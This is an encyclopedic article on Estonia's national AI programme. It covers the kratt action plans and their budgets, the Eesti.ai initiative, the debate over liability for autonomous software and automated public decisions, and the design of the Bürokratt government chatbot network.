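# Estonia's kratt AI strategy and the Bürokratt public-service assistant

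## The kratt programme and its action plans from 2019 to 2026

Estonia has run a national artificial intelligence programme since 2018. Officials call it the kratt programme, after a servant creature in Estonian folklore. It centres on a series of AI action plans (*kratikava*), which list measures with deadlines, responsible bodies and budgets. The first covered 2019–2021, the second 2022–2023, and the third runs to the end of 2026. The programme also led to the "kratt law" debate over who is responsible for harm caused by autonomous software, and to Bürokratt, a network of chatbots on public bodies' websites. In January 2026 the prime minister added a separate initiative, Eesti.ai, with much larger economic aims.

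### The word and its official meaning

According to e-Estonia, which promotes the country's digital state, the kratt of the old stories is a servant that its master builds out of hay and household objects and brings to life by making a pact with the devil. It then does whatever work he orders, even wicked work. *Kratid*, an article in the newspaper Eesti Elu, includes two details that make the name apt for software: a kratt does exactly what its master tells it to do, and an idle one turns on its owner.

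Officials chose the word with that danger in mind. Siim Sikkut, then the deputy secretary general for IT at the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications (Ministry of Economic Affairs), chaired the expert group that prepared the first plan. In his foreword to the report by Estonia's AI Taskforce (2019), he wrote that a third of Estonians thought modern kratts could bring many benefits, while 67 percent expected the state to be careful with them. He gave that caution as the reason for the name, because the new kratts, like the old ones, could do harm "if left unattended".

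The meaning of "kratt" narrowed early on. The Government Office's first announcement, *Estonia will have an artificial intelligence strategy* (2018), described kratts as "fully autonomous information systems". The expert group started from a similar sense, which included both narrow AI (software that can do one kind of task) and strong AI (software that could do any task a person can). It then excluded strong AI because no such system existed, and its final wording defined a kratt as a practical application of narrow AI that performs a specific function. A kratt may be pure software, such as a chatbot, or part of a robot, a drone or a driverless vehicle. The group distinguished kratts from ordinary software by their use of machine-learning algorithms, which have to find the right solution without a programmer writing out the steps. One public body delayed a project because its staff could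 not agree on what "kratt" and "machine learning" meant.

The current plan, *Tehisintellekti tegevuskava 2024–2026* (the third AI action plan), from the ministries of economic affairs, justice and education, defines AI more broadly. It adopts the 2023 wording of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), under which an AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This definition covers large language models, which compose answers in ordinary language and can do many different tasks. Officials still use the word kratt.

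### The digital state and who runs it

Estonia's government was unusually digital before it had an AI programme. Residents hold a digital identity, sign documents electronically and deal with most of the state online, and a data exchange layer called the X-Road links agencies' databases. The three ministries put the share of digital public services at 99 percent. Private firms lagged well behind, and when the expert group reported in 2019, Estonia ranked ninth in the EU's digital economy index overall but twentieth for companies' adoption of digital technology.

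The case for kratts was mostly about labour. The working-age population was falling, so the expert group expected little further economic growth from employment, and GDP per head was still only about 77 percent of the EU average. The group left the retraining of displaced workers out of its proposals because it saw Estonia's problem as a shortage of suitable workers, and because other ministries were already dealing with retraining.

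The Ministry of Economic Affairs led the programme until December 2024, and the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs has led it since January 2025, according to the National Audit Office of Estonia's *Overview of the development of AI solutions in public sector organisations* (2025). Under the first plan, the old Ministry of Justice drafted legislation, the Ministry of Education and Research funded research groups, and Enterprise Estonia, a state agency, gave grants to companies. Statistics Estonia worked on data governance. The Information System Authority (RIA) develops Bürokratt. The Government Office, which some English-language media call the State Chancellery, serves the prime minister. It coordinated the expert group in 2018 and now runs Eesti.ai.

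### From announcement to cabinet decision

On 27 March 2018 the Government Office and the Ministry of Economic Affairs announced that an expert group would draft a bill to allow fully autonomous systems in all areas of life, and would also write an AI strategy. The group, made up of state authorities, universities, companies and independent experts, had until April 2019. The consultancy EY supported the group and prepared its report. In May 2019 the group reported that Estonia needed no separate kratt act, only changes to existing laws. Most of its proposals concerned money, skills and data.

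By May 2019 public bodies had put 16 AI solutions into use or testing, up from only a few a year earlier. The agricultural registers agency used its monitoring data to check whether farmers had mown the meadows for which they received support. The Unemployment Insurance Fund profiled jobseekers and suggested vacancies, and the police predicted where highway patrols would be needed, but none of these systems made decisions on its own.

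Estonia's AI Taskforce then decided not to name priority fields, which shaped the first plan. Its members argued that a short list would hold back the fields left off it, and that Estonia did not yet know where AI would be useful. They wanted as many pilots as possible in as many fields as possible for about two years, followed by a long-term strategy in 2021 that drew on the experience. In keeping with this approach, the targets were numbers of projects and adopters. An existing government agenda already called for 50 kratts by 2021. The taskforce proposed to raise the number of institutions using them from 10 to 25 by the end of 2020, and the number of reusable basic components from zero to five. It estimated the initial investment for 50 kratts at 7–8 million euros.

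The report is most concrete about the obstacles. Public bodies complained most often that their officials lacked the skills to plan and start projects. Several projects had waited more than a year because the institution could not hire a specialist and would not use an outside project manager. Other bodies feared failure because they might have to repay EU structural funds if a project missed its objectives. The Ministry of Economic Affairs already offered grants of up to 100,000 euros for prototypes and preliminary analyses, with no repayment if the idea failed, and the group wanted funding on these terms to continue after 2020. It also proposed chief data officers in the ministries, free components that any agency could retrain on its own data, and an online course modelled on Finland's *Elements of AI*, at about 250,000 euros over two years. For companies, it proposed grants of up to 50,000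 euros for pilots and up to 200,000 euros for products, with the firm paying 30 percent.

The e-Estonia Council, a government committee on digital society, approved the action plan on 5 June, as reported in Estonian World's *Estonia approves the action plan for implementing AI*. The cabinet adopted the plan on 25 July 2019.

### The 2019–2021 plan

The text that the cabinet adopted, *Estonia's national artificial intelligence strategy 2019-2021* (Government of Estonia, 2019), is little more than a table of 52 numbered lines: 30 on the public sector, 12 on the private sector, nine on research and education, and one on the legal environment.

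| Part | Measure | Deadline | Responsible body | Budget (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public sector | Research on automatic AI-based decision support in state institutions | December 2021 | Ministry of Economic Affairs; Ministry of Education and Research | 805,260 |
| Public sector | Online course to raise public awareness of AI | Launch by April 2020 | Ministry of Economic Affairs | Up to 300,000 |
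| Public sector | Concept and pilot for Bürokratt | December 2019; September 2020 | Ministry of Economic Affairs | Dependent on the concept |
| Private sector | Support for STACC, a competence centre for machine learning and data science | Ongoing | Enterprise Estonia | Up to 3 million, 2019–2021 |
| Private sector | New grants of up to 50,000 per AI pilot, for at least 40 pilots | November 2020 | Ministry of Economic Affairs | Dependent on applications |
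| Research and education | Three research groups: AI and machine learning; data science; robot-human cooperation | Ongoing, 2018–2022 | Ministry of Education and Research | 1.5 million a year |
| Research and education | Master's programme in data science at the University of Tartu, for at least 50 students | Teaching from September 2020 | Ministry of Economic Affairs | 233,000 in 2020; 764,000 for 2022–2023 |
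| Legal environment | "Kratt-law" package of amendments | To parliament by June 2020 | Ministry of Justice | None |

The plan's headline figure was "at least 10M euros" over three years. The government said that this sum counted existing funding and took no account of what the measures might need. The lines with a figure for 2019–2021 add up to about 9.7 million euros. More than three quarters of this went to university research and one technology centre, with 4.5 million for the running grant to the three research groups and 3 million for the competence centre. The plan estimated at least 500,000 euros for AI projects in government agencies in 2019–2020, a small fraction of the 7–8 million that the expert group had thought necessary, although agencies could also apply to general funds for digital government. The table also lists a 50-million-euro programme for the digitalisation of companies,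 but nobody could say in advance how much of it would go to AI. *National AI Strategy 1.0* (2025), the OECD's database entry on the plan, gives a figure of 3.5 million euros a year, which is consistent with the three-year total.

Some of the expert group's proposals were weakened before they reached the cabinet. The proposal for chief data officers, for example, became a promise to prepare a budget request by February 2020. Other measures cost almost nothing and may have mattered more. The Ministry of Economic Affairs promised to change its funding conditions from 2021 so that any agency wanting money for a new IT system would have to build it to produce data that later AI projects could use. A steering group under the same ministry was to monitor the work and report to the e-Estonia Council once a year.

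### The 2022–2023 plan

In its second plan, the government doubled funding to at least 20 million euros over two years. A further 100 million euros was for general digitisation, some of it for AI. *Estonia's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (Kratt Strategy) for 2022–2023*, from the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications, kept the same basic division into public sector, companies, research and law. It also kept the 1.5 million euros a year for research, the training of officials and the reusable components.

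The new plan had a separate part on data, and the ministry wanted 1,800 open datasets by 2023, up from 709. "Human-centred and trustworthy" AI, a phrase used by the European Commission, became a stated aim. A new body, AI and Robotics Estonia (AIRE), helps industrial firms test such technology before they invest in it. The 2019 plan had only a line about drawing up the concept for a hub of this kind. Three separate tasks replaced the single kratt-law package: amending the Administrative Procedure Act to permit automated decisions, negotiating the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, and working on civil liability rules.

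The targets for the end of 2023 were again mostly counts:

- 130 AI solutions in public institutions, up from 80, and 60 institutions using AI, up from 40
- 10 widely used digital services with an AI component, 40 open-source components, and the launch of Bürokratt
- 150 feasibility assessments for companies, 27 pilot or demonstration projects, and AI training for 450 industry employees

Unlike the other targets, the one for widely used services at least concerns whether AI reaches many people, which arguably makes it the best of them. In a count of solutions, a rarely used prototype has the same weight as a national service.

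The task of producing a roadmap for shared computing infrastructure was carried over from each plan to the next. Under the 2019 plan, the Ministry of Economic Affairs was to produce it by February 2021. The second plan set a deadline of September 2023 for a roadmap based on the government cloud, and the third plan moved the deadline to the third quarter of 2024.

### The 2024–2026 plan

The third plan is longer and more expensive, and it has separate parts for language technology and high-performance computing. It is meant to carry out the goals of a white paper on data and AI for 2024–2030, which is the nearest thing to the long-term strategy that the expert group wanted in 2021. To prepare the plan, officials surveyed 2,150 residents about their hopes and fears and interviewed 220 specialists and other interested people.

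Sources give different figures for the plan's cost. The three ministries committed at least 85 million euros, which, as in 2019, was already in the budget. The National Audit Office put the plan at a little over 60 million, and it is unclear which lines account for the difference. Its figure for digital government as a whole in the same years was 243 million. In the auditors' breakdown, 12 million goes directly to creating AI solutions, and the rest to supporting work such as research, education, language technology, computing and regulation. The 12 million matches the plan's line for flexible funding of public-sector AI projects. Other large lines are 9.8 million for a competence centre to connect government, companies and universities, 9.7 million for AI adoption plans in at least 70 public bodies, and 5.8 million for Bürokratt, which 100 institutions were to be using by the end of 2026.

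By the same date the ministries wanted 300 AI solutions in the public sector, up from 130, and 85 institutions using them, up from 60. If 12 million euros is divided among the 170 solutions to be added in three years, each gets about 70,000 euros, roughly half of what the expert group had estimated per kratt in 2019. The sum is plausible, because agencies can add their own money and ready-made language models have made some applications much cheaper to build, but it leaves little for upkeep. Every ministry was also to name a person responsible for AI by the end of 2025, and 500 public-sector managers and employees were to receive training each year. The goal for companies was to raise the share using AI from 5.2 percent in the EU's 2023 survey to 26 percent by 2026 and 75 percent by 2030.

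According to the auditors, the purpose changed across the three plans. The first was mainly meant to build the basic capacity to use AI, while the current one is meant to make the state more efficient and online services more accessible.

### Eesti.ai

On 27 January 2026 Prime Minister Kristen Michal launched Eesti.ai with a group of technology entrepreneurs. *Government launched the Eesti.ai initiative together with leading entrepreneurs* (2026), the government's statement, sets far more ambitious goals than the kratt plans did. It aims to "essentially double the value of Estonian people's work by 2035" and to grow the economy by 25 percent in five years and 50 percent in ten, or 20 billion euros. The reasoning is the same as in 2019 but more strongly stated. Michal said at the launch that a falling population and a wish to keep taxes low made wider use of technology unavoidable (Estonian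 World, *Estonia bets on artificial intelligence to offset demographic decline*).

An advisory council under the prime minister, chaired by Markus Villig of the ride-hailing company Bolt, chooses the projects. Gołębiowska (2026) reports in *Eesti.ai*, an analysis for the Institute of Central Europe in Lublin, that the first six members all came from technology, investment or building the digital state, and drew criticism for including no women and no specialists in ethics, law or AI research. Three more people then joined, including an AI researcher from Caltech and a policy researcher from the Future of Life Institute.

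In April 2026 the council approved 15 projects. They include AI tools to halve the time that family doctors and ambulance crews spend on documentation, vouchers of 20,000 euros for companies that want to try AI, and development grants of 100,000 to 500,000 euros. The Institute of the Estonian Language is to collect 10,000 human evaluations to improve how open-source language models handle Estonian. The council's statement, reprinted as o-mag.eu's *Estonia's ambition*, gives a growth figure of 1–2 percent a year, or 400–800 million euros, if Estonia becomes Europe's leader in AI use within ten years. The January goal of 50 percent growth in a decade needs about 4 percent a year. The two figures are consistent only if most of the growth comes from somewhere other than AI, but the government did not present the goal that way in January.

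With Eesti.ai, the government gave up the breadth that the expert group had insisted on. Council member Sten Tamkivi spoke of a few high-impact projects with significant results within 18 months, and Gołębiowska sees this as a marked shift from kratt plans that paid for dozens of parallel pilots. The kratt plan continues, however. When she wrote in May, the government had not yet announced the full budget for Eesti.ai, and the first phase was to draw partly on money from the 2024–2026 plan.

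In June the council went beyond its first list and backed official digital identities for AI agents, software that carries out tasks for a person as well as answering questions. According to the Government of Estonia in *Prime Minister Michal* (2026), an owner could then let an agent view data but not act on it, or make payments only up to a set limit, without giving it all of the owner's rights. The business paper Деловые ведомости reported in *Лукас Ильвес возглавит внедрение ИИ в государственном секторе Эстонии* (2026) that Luukas Ilves, a former government chief information officer, would lead public-sector AI adoption on the council from October. The Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs already has that job under the action plan.

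Training has moved faster than the other projects, but it has led to an open dispute over who does what. About 1,200 people attended pilot workshops between April and June, and the goal is to reach 100,000 within 18 months. In October the Government Office invited bids to build and run a training platform, minu.eesti.ai, with 1,000 short lessons and a network of at least 50 trainers. The budget is 10 million euros (Daily Baltic, *State Chancellery seeks partner for 10 million euro AI training platform*, 2026), as much as the whole first kratt plan. A week later the Ministry of Education and Research wrote to ask why the state needed a new portal when it already had an education portal, a continuing-education system called Juhan and the Digital State Academy. It also asked to see any analysis behind the decision (Daily Baltic, *Education ministry challenges plan for new AI training portal*,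 2026).

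## The proposed kratt law on liability for autonomous software

Estonia's proposed kratt law was meant to clarify who is liable when a machine-learning system injures someone. Developers choose the system's data, objective and type of algorithm, but training determines the rest, so the system can behave in ways they did not intend. After an injury, the developer, the manufacturer and the user can each argue that the mistake was someone else's.

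Parliament never passed the proposed kratt law. Promotional texts that mention an Estonian AI law of 2018 seem to refer to a bill that was only announced that year. In June 2026 parliament passed a law on automated decisions by public bodies, but it governs administrative procedure and has little to do with liability for harm.

### The options from 2017 to 2019

The most radical proposal was to make the software itself legally liable. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons". Estonian officials discussed a milder version, the "robot-agent", with a status between a legal person and property. The best argument for either is the analogy with companies. A company can own money and lose a lawsuit, and a person it injures does not have to find out which employee was at fault. A robot with its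 own insurance fund would likewise give the victim a single defendant.

The government began with the idea of a single general act. This was appealing because it was clear: a firm with a new product or a judge with a new kind of case would have found the rules in one place.

Meanwhile, Estonia was already legislating field by field. Parliament amended the Traffic Act in 2017 to allow delivery robots on pavements, and in 2019 it authorised automated decisions on taxes, environmental charges and unemployment insurance. This approach lets legislators fit each rule to the danger, so they can treat reversible errors, such as a wrong tax refund, differently from irreversible harm, such as a death.

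The lawyers who advised the government preferred to amend existing law. Estonia already had rules on dangerous things, defective products and wrongs by the state, and most of them applied regardless of the technology. In *Estonia*, a survey of the country's law on automated decisions, Nyman-Metcalf (2026) describes this approach as deliberate policy since the first digital services around 2000. Lawmakers treat technology as a tool and fit it into general legislation.

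### The 2019 legal analysis

The government commissioned the analysis from Tallinn University of Technology. Nyman-Metcalf, a member of the legal working group, gives two reasons why the analysis advised against a single AI law: the issues were too disparate, and much of the technology was not developed enough for meaningful regulation. The first reason is plausible, since the legal chapter of the Estonian AI Taskforce's report covered pricing algorithms that form cartels, fines from speed cameras and the taxation of work done by robots, which one act could hardly have regulated usefully.

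The taskforce also rejected legal personality, which it thought would create "illusionary legal certainty" and leave the question of liability unresolved. It argued that kratts were human tools and would remain so for the foreseeable future, and that no known system had intentions independent of people. This is not a very good argument, since a company is a legal person and has no intentions apart from those of its people either. A better argument is that software owns nothing, so some person would have to pay into its fund, and the law might as well hold that person liable directly.

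The taskforce proposed a rule of attribution instead of a new kind of legal person. In private dealings, a kratt's actions would count as its user's. When a public body used a kratt to exercise public power, the kratt's actions would count as that body's, and the body could not escape responsibility by blaming the developer's mistake or faulty data. The taskforce also wanted to remove requirements for human participation that served no purpose, such as some signatures.

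In criminal law, the taskforce proposed extending "instrumental execution", the doctrine that a person who uses something else to commit an offence is still the offender. If a company used a kratt for its own benefit, prosecutors could attribute the act both to the company and to the manager with the most immediate control over the kratt. Building a kratt that endangers property or the environment would become a separate offence. On product safety, the taskforce mainly waited for the European Commission, whose own experts were working on the subject, but it wanted a review of the burden of proof.

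The taskforce changed least on private liability, the original subject. It stated clearly that those who benefit from self-learning software should bear the risk of its errors, even unpredictable ones. But it saw no immediate need for a special rule to this effect, and said judges should decide case by case how strict the liability should be. That was defensible in 2019, when there were few kratts and hardly any accidents, but it means the first victims have to establish the law at their own expense.

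### A delivery robot injures a pedestrian

Suppose a delivery company's robot fails to detect a woman in a dark coat on a pavement in Tallinn and knocks her down, breaking her hip. The company bought the robot from a manufacturer, and the robot's software has been learning from its trips ever since.

Under ordinary fault-based liability, the woman has a good claim if the company was careless, for example by skipping maintenance or ignoring earlier near misses. If it serviced the robot, supervised it remotely and installed every update, it owes her nothing, even though it was earning money from the trip.

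Under section 1056 of the Law of Obligations Act, a person in control of a major source of danger is liable for the harm that results from that danger, however careful they were. According to Estonia's AI Taskforce, their only defence is force majeure, meaning an outside event that nobody could have prevented. The woman therefore wins if the robot counts as a major source of danger, which is not obvious. Courts in many countries apply the label to motor vehicles, nuclear power plants and main switchboards. The taskforce thought that software was not dangerous in itself, but that stricter liability deserved consideration for service robots, especially in cases of injury and death. A delivery robot is a borderline case, since it is light and slow but moves among people who are not expecting it. If the court decides that it is a major source of danger, the company pays and may then try to recover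 some of the money from the manufacturer. The taskforce suggested voluntary or compulsory liability insurance for such risks.

The woman can also sue the manufacturer under the product liability rules, which don't require carelessness either. She has to prove her injury, a defect in the robot and the link between them. To show a defect in a trained vision system, she would need the robot's data and an expert to interpret it, and the taskforce warned that consumers might find this technically impossible. Even if she succeeds, the manufacturer avoids liability by proving that nobody could have detected the defect with the scientific knowledge available when the robot went on sale. Makers of learning systems could use this defence often, because these systems are inherently hard to predict. EU law allowed member states to abolish the defence, and five had done so for at least some products,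 but Estonia had kept it.

Strict liability would therefore serve the woman best, and it is also the route on which the taskforce left the law most uncertain.

### When an algorithm may decide

After the expert group reported, the Ministry of Justice drew up a legislative-intent document, in which an Estonian ministry explains what it wants to regulate before drafting a bill. Härmand (2023) writes in *AI Systems' Impact on the Recognition of Foreign Judgements* that the document aimed to protect fundamental rights and make the use of AI and automated decisions in public administration transparent. The debate had moved from compensation for harm to what the state may automate. Härmand, now a judge, was previously the ministry's deputy secretary general for legislative policy.

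The fullest treatment of that question is *A Kratt as an Administrative Body* (2020), by two people close to the legislation: Ivo Pilving, who chairs the Administrative Law Chamber of the Supreme Court, and Monika Mikiver, then an adviser at the Ministry of Justice. Pilving and Mikiver had little trouble assigning responsibility for a decision to the institution that uses the algorithm. They were more worried about whether the institution could lawfully use an algorithm to make the decision at all.

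The Estonian constitution allows public bodies to exercise authority only on the basis of law. An official who uses an algorithm only to help prepare a decision, for instance to forecast emissions before granting an environmental permit, stays in control and needs no special authorisation. Parliament may have to approve the arrangement if the official simply accepts the algorithm's output or no longer takes part. The Tallinn University of Technology lawyers had proposed a general clause that would let any administrative body issue decisions automatically. Pilving and Mikiver thought such a broad power might breach the constitution.

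They also doubted that a learning system could apply the law in the required sense. Statutes are full of terms that need interpreting, such as "overriding public interest". Machine learning finds statistical patterns in past cases, but an official also has to deal with cases unlike any before, such as a new cross-border tax avoidance scheme.

Discretion makes this harder, because here the law deliberately leaves the choice to the official. Pilving and Mikiver take the example of a fish-processing plant infected with a dangerous bacterium. The authorities must weigh consumers' health (*i*) against the owner's freedom to do business (*j*), and the legal theorist Robert Alexy has a formula for such conflicts:

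$$W_{i,j} = \frac{I_i \cdot W_i \cdot R_i}{I_j \cdot W_j \cdot R_j}$$

*I* is the damage to a principle if it gives way, *W* on the right-hand side is the general importance of that principle, and *R* is the probability of the damage. If the result is greater than 1, health prevails and the authorities may close the plant. *R* is higher for the business than for health because closure makes bankruptcy certain, while contaminated fish is only a possibility. A computer can do the arithmetic, but somebody has to supply the numbers, which requires a value judgement about how much illness outweighs how many lost jobs, and there are too few similar cases to train a model on. They conclude that handing a complex discretionary decision entirely to an algorithm would be "a gross breach of discretion", though an official may use one as an aid.

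Estonian law also gives people the right to a hearing before a decision and to reasons after it. The hearing matters because an algorithm can use only the facts in its data. For example, if years of records show that a man always completes his weekly workout, an algorithm would wrongly predict that he will complete it in the week he breaks his leg. The right to reasons entitles a citizen to know why the authority applied a particular provision and interpreted it as it did, but techniques for explaining machine-learning models can show only which variables influenced the result. When teachers in Houston went to court over dismissals based on an algorithm, the school administrator could not explain how it worked.

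Part of Pilving and Mikiver's 2020 argument is out of date, because large language models can now handle the content of legal texts far better than the systems they had in mind. But they also anticipated programs that compose legal-sounding justifications from earlier ones, and objected that a public body must give its genuine reasons. That objection still applies, however well a program writes. They accepted machine-written drafts if an official carefully checks the substance.

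They would let computers make routine decisions under clear rules, such as decisions on taxes and social benefits. Full automation is also acceptable in less mechanical cases if the decision favours the person and he or she can ask for a human review, perhaps within a month. An official should examine and approve decisions of moderate complexity, and people should make the hard ones.

Much of the routine work was already automatic. The tax authority adds companies to the VAT register and removes them without human involvement, according to Nyman-Metcalf. The Unemployment Insurance Fund has granted benefits automatically since October 2019 and rejected applications automatically since February 2023.

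In the public sector, the attribution rule of 2019 largely came to apply without a kratt law, as courts used existing law to decide challenges to automated systems. In a 2023 case about school places, the Tallinn Administrative Court held that the authority that orders an IT system and sets its parameters is responsible for their correctness and must correct a wrong result. In a 2022 forestry case, the claimants argued that the constitution gave no clear basis for using AI and that AI could not exercise discretion. The authority answered that it had used semi-automatic processing with criteria set by officials, and the court found the claimants' rights protected because unclear cases could go to a full procedure with human involvement. Pilving concluded in a later article, which Härmand summarises, that Estonia's rules on state liability were well suited to automated decisions.

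### The bills on automated decisions

Bill 634, the first to follow from the ministry's document, would have amended the Administrative Procedure Act. It stalled and then lapsed when parliament's term ended in 2023. The government later introduced a similar bill, Bill 866. In its comments on the draft, *Arvamus Haldusmenetluse seaduse muutmise seaduse eelnoule*, a university complained that the explanatory memorandum paid too little attention to the effects on fundamental rights.

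The main dispute was about discretion. The first draft of the bill required a special law to automate any decision that involved discretion or an undefined legal concept. The Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs later decided this was too restrictive, because many decisions that a computer could easily make involve undefined concepts. The conservative party Isamaa wanted to ban automation in both situations. On 4 June 2026, the constitutional committee of the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, rejected the ban by six votes to one and adopted the ministry's wording (Riigikogu, 2026). Under that wording, a public body may automate a discretionary decision only in the cases and by the procedure laid down in a special law, but a decision no longer needs a special law merely because it involves an undefined legal concept.

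The committee's wording is close to what Pilving and Mikiver wanted on discretion, since parliament has to authorise each kind of discretionary decision separately. It is looser on undefined concepts, because a public body may automate a decision that depends on a term such as "public interest" without asking parliament. Pilving and Mikiver had argued that such terms call for the same sort of value judgement as a discretionary choice. The committee invited Pilving to its hearing on 2 June, which gave him another chance to make the case in person (Riigikogu, *PÕSK protokoll nr 170*, 2026).

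The Supreme Court's administrative chamber wanted the law to require an e-seal, the electronic stamp that proves which institution issued a document, on every automated decision. A ministry official showed the committee a motor vehicle tax decision, which takes effect as a database entry. The system produces a file and adds an e-seal only when the taxpayer downloads the decision. The committee's chair explained that a seal added on download may not show when the authority made the decision. The ministry replied that every decision must carry its date anyway, and that a knowingly false date is forgery.

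Parliament passed the bill on 17 June 2026 by 46 votes to 7 with 2 abstentions, according to the Riigikogu's *Protokoll nr 110* (2026). That was six years after the first action plan's deadline for a bill. In its summary, the Riigikogu said that people must receive clear notice of how the automated procedure works, so that they know why an authority is making a decision about them and how to challenge it. The committee's text also provides for personal contact with an official and a right to be heard, but none of these provisions helps the woman with the broken hip.

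### The turn to EU law

According to Nyman-Metcalf, the plan for a general kratt law ended in 2021, when the European Commission announced its plans for an AI regulation. The Estonian government dropped the idea of a national law and focused on the EU negotiations. The resulting AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It imposes duties on those who develop and use AI systems, with the strictest for high-risk uses, and leaves member states to name the supervisory authorities and set penalties. It does not give injured people a right to compensation.

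The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused a system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so Estonian law still governs fault-based claims and strict liability under section 1056.

The new Product Liability Directive remains, and member states must bring it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products placed on the market after that date. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects that arise from updates or continued learning under their control. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, the court can presume it,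 provided the claimant shows that it is likely. These rules address the burden of proof that Estonia's AI Taskforce complained about in 2019 and would greatly strengthen the injured pedestrian's claim against the manufacturer. By default, manufacturers can still argue in their defence that the defect was undiscoverable.

### Codes for AI agents

In June 2026, the Eesti.ai council backed digital identities, or codes, for AI agents. These resemble the old robot-agent mostly in name. The robot-agent would have had its own legal status, whereas a code would only identify the person or company an agent acts for and the limits of what it may do.

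A code showing whose agent is acting and whether a payment is within its limit would still be useful. The rule proposed in 2019, that a kratt's actions count as its user's, works only if the other party can find out who the user is. This may be far from clear when software shops or files applications online. But the code would not by itself settle liability. Suppose an agent with a limit of 100 euros orders the wrong medicine for 40 euros, and the buyer falls ill after taking it. The code shows whose agent placed the order and that the payment was within the limit. Whether the buyer, the pharmacy or the agent's developer bears the loss still depends on contract law and the Law of Obligations Act.

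## Bürokratt: its aims and how it works

The name Bürokratt is a pun on "kratt" and "bureaucrat". The network of chatbots is meant to let people deal with the state without knowing which agency handles their problem. In late 2026 the chatbots could answer questions and pass people on to human staff, but voice, transactions and cross-border services were still plans.

### The 2020 vision

The Ministry of Economic Affairs published its vision paper for Bürokratt on 24 February 2020, according to the OECD's *Burokratt* (2025). The state had about 3,000 e-services, and people struggled to find the right one. According to a case study by Apolitical, a network for public servants, agencies had also begun to build their own chatbots, so people had to work out which chatbot to ask as well.

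The ministry wanted people to be able to settle everything in one conversation on one device, by voice, text or sign language. Interoperable Europe's *Government Virtual Assistant Bürokratt*, a summary on an EU portal for public-sector software, describes a conversation that would usually begin with a message from the state, such as a reminder to renew a driving licence. The person would then approve an application, payment or contract within the conversation, whereas today they might need a digital signature. Private services would also be available. Computer Weekly's *AI assistant Bürokratt to reduce bureaucracy in Estonian government* gives the example of Bürokratt connecting to a bank, with the customer's consent, and filling in a mortgage application.

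The planners cared most about voice interaction. If people could talk to the state in Estonian, they would need no computer skills, and the government might not have to develop more websites and apps. The planners also limited automation so that people would still make significant decisions themselves.

The vision required a network rather than a single chatbot. With a single chatbot, one body would have to collect the knowledge of the whole state, keep it current and handle every conversation. In a network, each agency maintains its own part, and the parts are connected so that the user sees one channel. Thian reports in *Estonia eyes cross-border interoperability for Bürokratt, its ‘Siri of public services’* that the government accepted it could not compete with the big technology companies' assistants and saw its own role as connecting services. People might then not need a state-built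 assistant, because they could reach the state through the one that came with their phone. The drawback is that the network depends on every agency doing its part well and cooperating with the others.

The government planned to link Bürokratt with AuroraAI, a Finnish programme, so that people could use Bürokratt across borders. For example, a pregnant Estonian woman in Finland would be able to use it to arrange transport to hospital.

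### From weather forecasts to a language model

Ott Velsberg, the government's chief data officer, said that the first 18 months of the project went into testing whether the idea was useful and could work. He then formed a team of 13 and drew ten of them from outside the public sector because government had few people with the right data skills. After a beta test in 2021, he told Computer Weekly that voice-based assistants were now a reality for Estonians.

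The planned first release was much more modest. It was due in May 2022 and would start with personalised weather forecasts, according to Computer Weekly's *The birth of Estonia's digital civil servant*. Velsberg called this "a safe and foolproof solution" and did not want to begin with something riskier, such as ordering documents. The team planned to support Estonian, Russian and English, and considered Latvian because many of the fishermen who apply to fish in Estonian waters are Latvian. Speech was harder, and the government hoped to collect at least 4,000 hours of donated recordings in 2022 and to have speech recognition that was 95 percent accurate by 2025, about as good as a human listener.

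In the spring of 2022 the developers began publishing their plans, daily code and results. Rainer Türner, Bürokratt's architect at RIA, explained that partners around the world and the agencies that would use the software needed the same information at all times. Anyone may reuse the code free of charge under the MIT licence.

The first joint project, with Microsoft and the Estonian firm Net Group, produced a prototype called Distributed Message Rooms. RIA's *Virtual assistant brings the benefits of technologies to every citizen* (2022) describes it as the first central component of the network. It carries messages between agencies' copies of Bürokratt and keeps the rules on who may communicate with whom. RIA names Net Group, Fujitsu Estonia and Devtailor as the main contractors. França's University of Tartu master's thesis, *Democratic Legitimacy of algorithmic public services across Citizen–System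 Interfaces* (2026), also lists Texta, Solita and STACC, the competence centre that the first action plan supported.

Staff set up the early chatbots by entering typical questions with an answer to each, and the software used machine learning to recognise which question a user was asking. This approach was laborious because staff had to add every new topic by hand and revise the answers whenever a rule changed. It also suited a small country badly because, as Velsberg pointed out, many agencies receive too few requests to train a model well.

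RIA has since been moving to retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches for relevant documents and a large language model writes an answer from them. An agency no longer needs a large stock of past questions, only documents that cover the subject. RIA first tried the new version on id.ee, its help site for electronic identity. The change also introduces a new kind of error, because a language model can misstate a correct document, while the accuracy of a prepared answer depends on the official who wrote it.

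### One enquiry from start to finish

In December 2024 the government sent public bodies a form for disclosing the algorithms they used, due by 14 February 2025. It planned to publish the answers and use them to build a public register. RIA's answers for Bürokratt, in *Algoritmi kasutuse ülevaade* (2024), are detailed enough to follow an enquiry through the system.

For example, a person who cannot sign documents with their ID card can open the chat window on id.ee and type a question in ordinary Estonian. The agency chooses the chat's hours, which can be all day and night.

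The software then searches for relevant text, mainly in the agency's own material, such as frequently asked questions, instructions and service descriptions. For general questions it also uses legislation from Riigi Teataja, the official gazette, and articles from the state portal eesti.ee. RIA was adding more sources because the information people need is spread over many sites.

A language model writes a reply from what the software has found and attaches a reference to the source. The user has to open the source to check whether the model read it correctly. The agency's staff can make the same check if the user complains.

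A customer service agent takes over the conversation if the chatbot cannot help or the user asks for an agent. If the chatbot breaks down, the software sends users straight to staff. This arrangement is sensible during office hours, but presumably nobody is available to take over in the middle of the night.

If the agent needs to look at the man's records, the agent asks him to prove his identity by logging in through TARA, the state's authentication service. The two then continue in what RIA calls the "back room" of the chat. The chatbot no longer takes part, so the language model does not receive the personal data that the agent retrieves from state databases.

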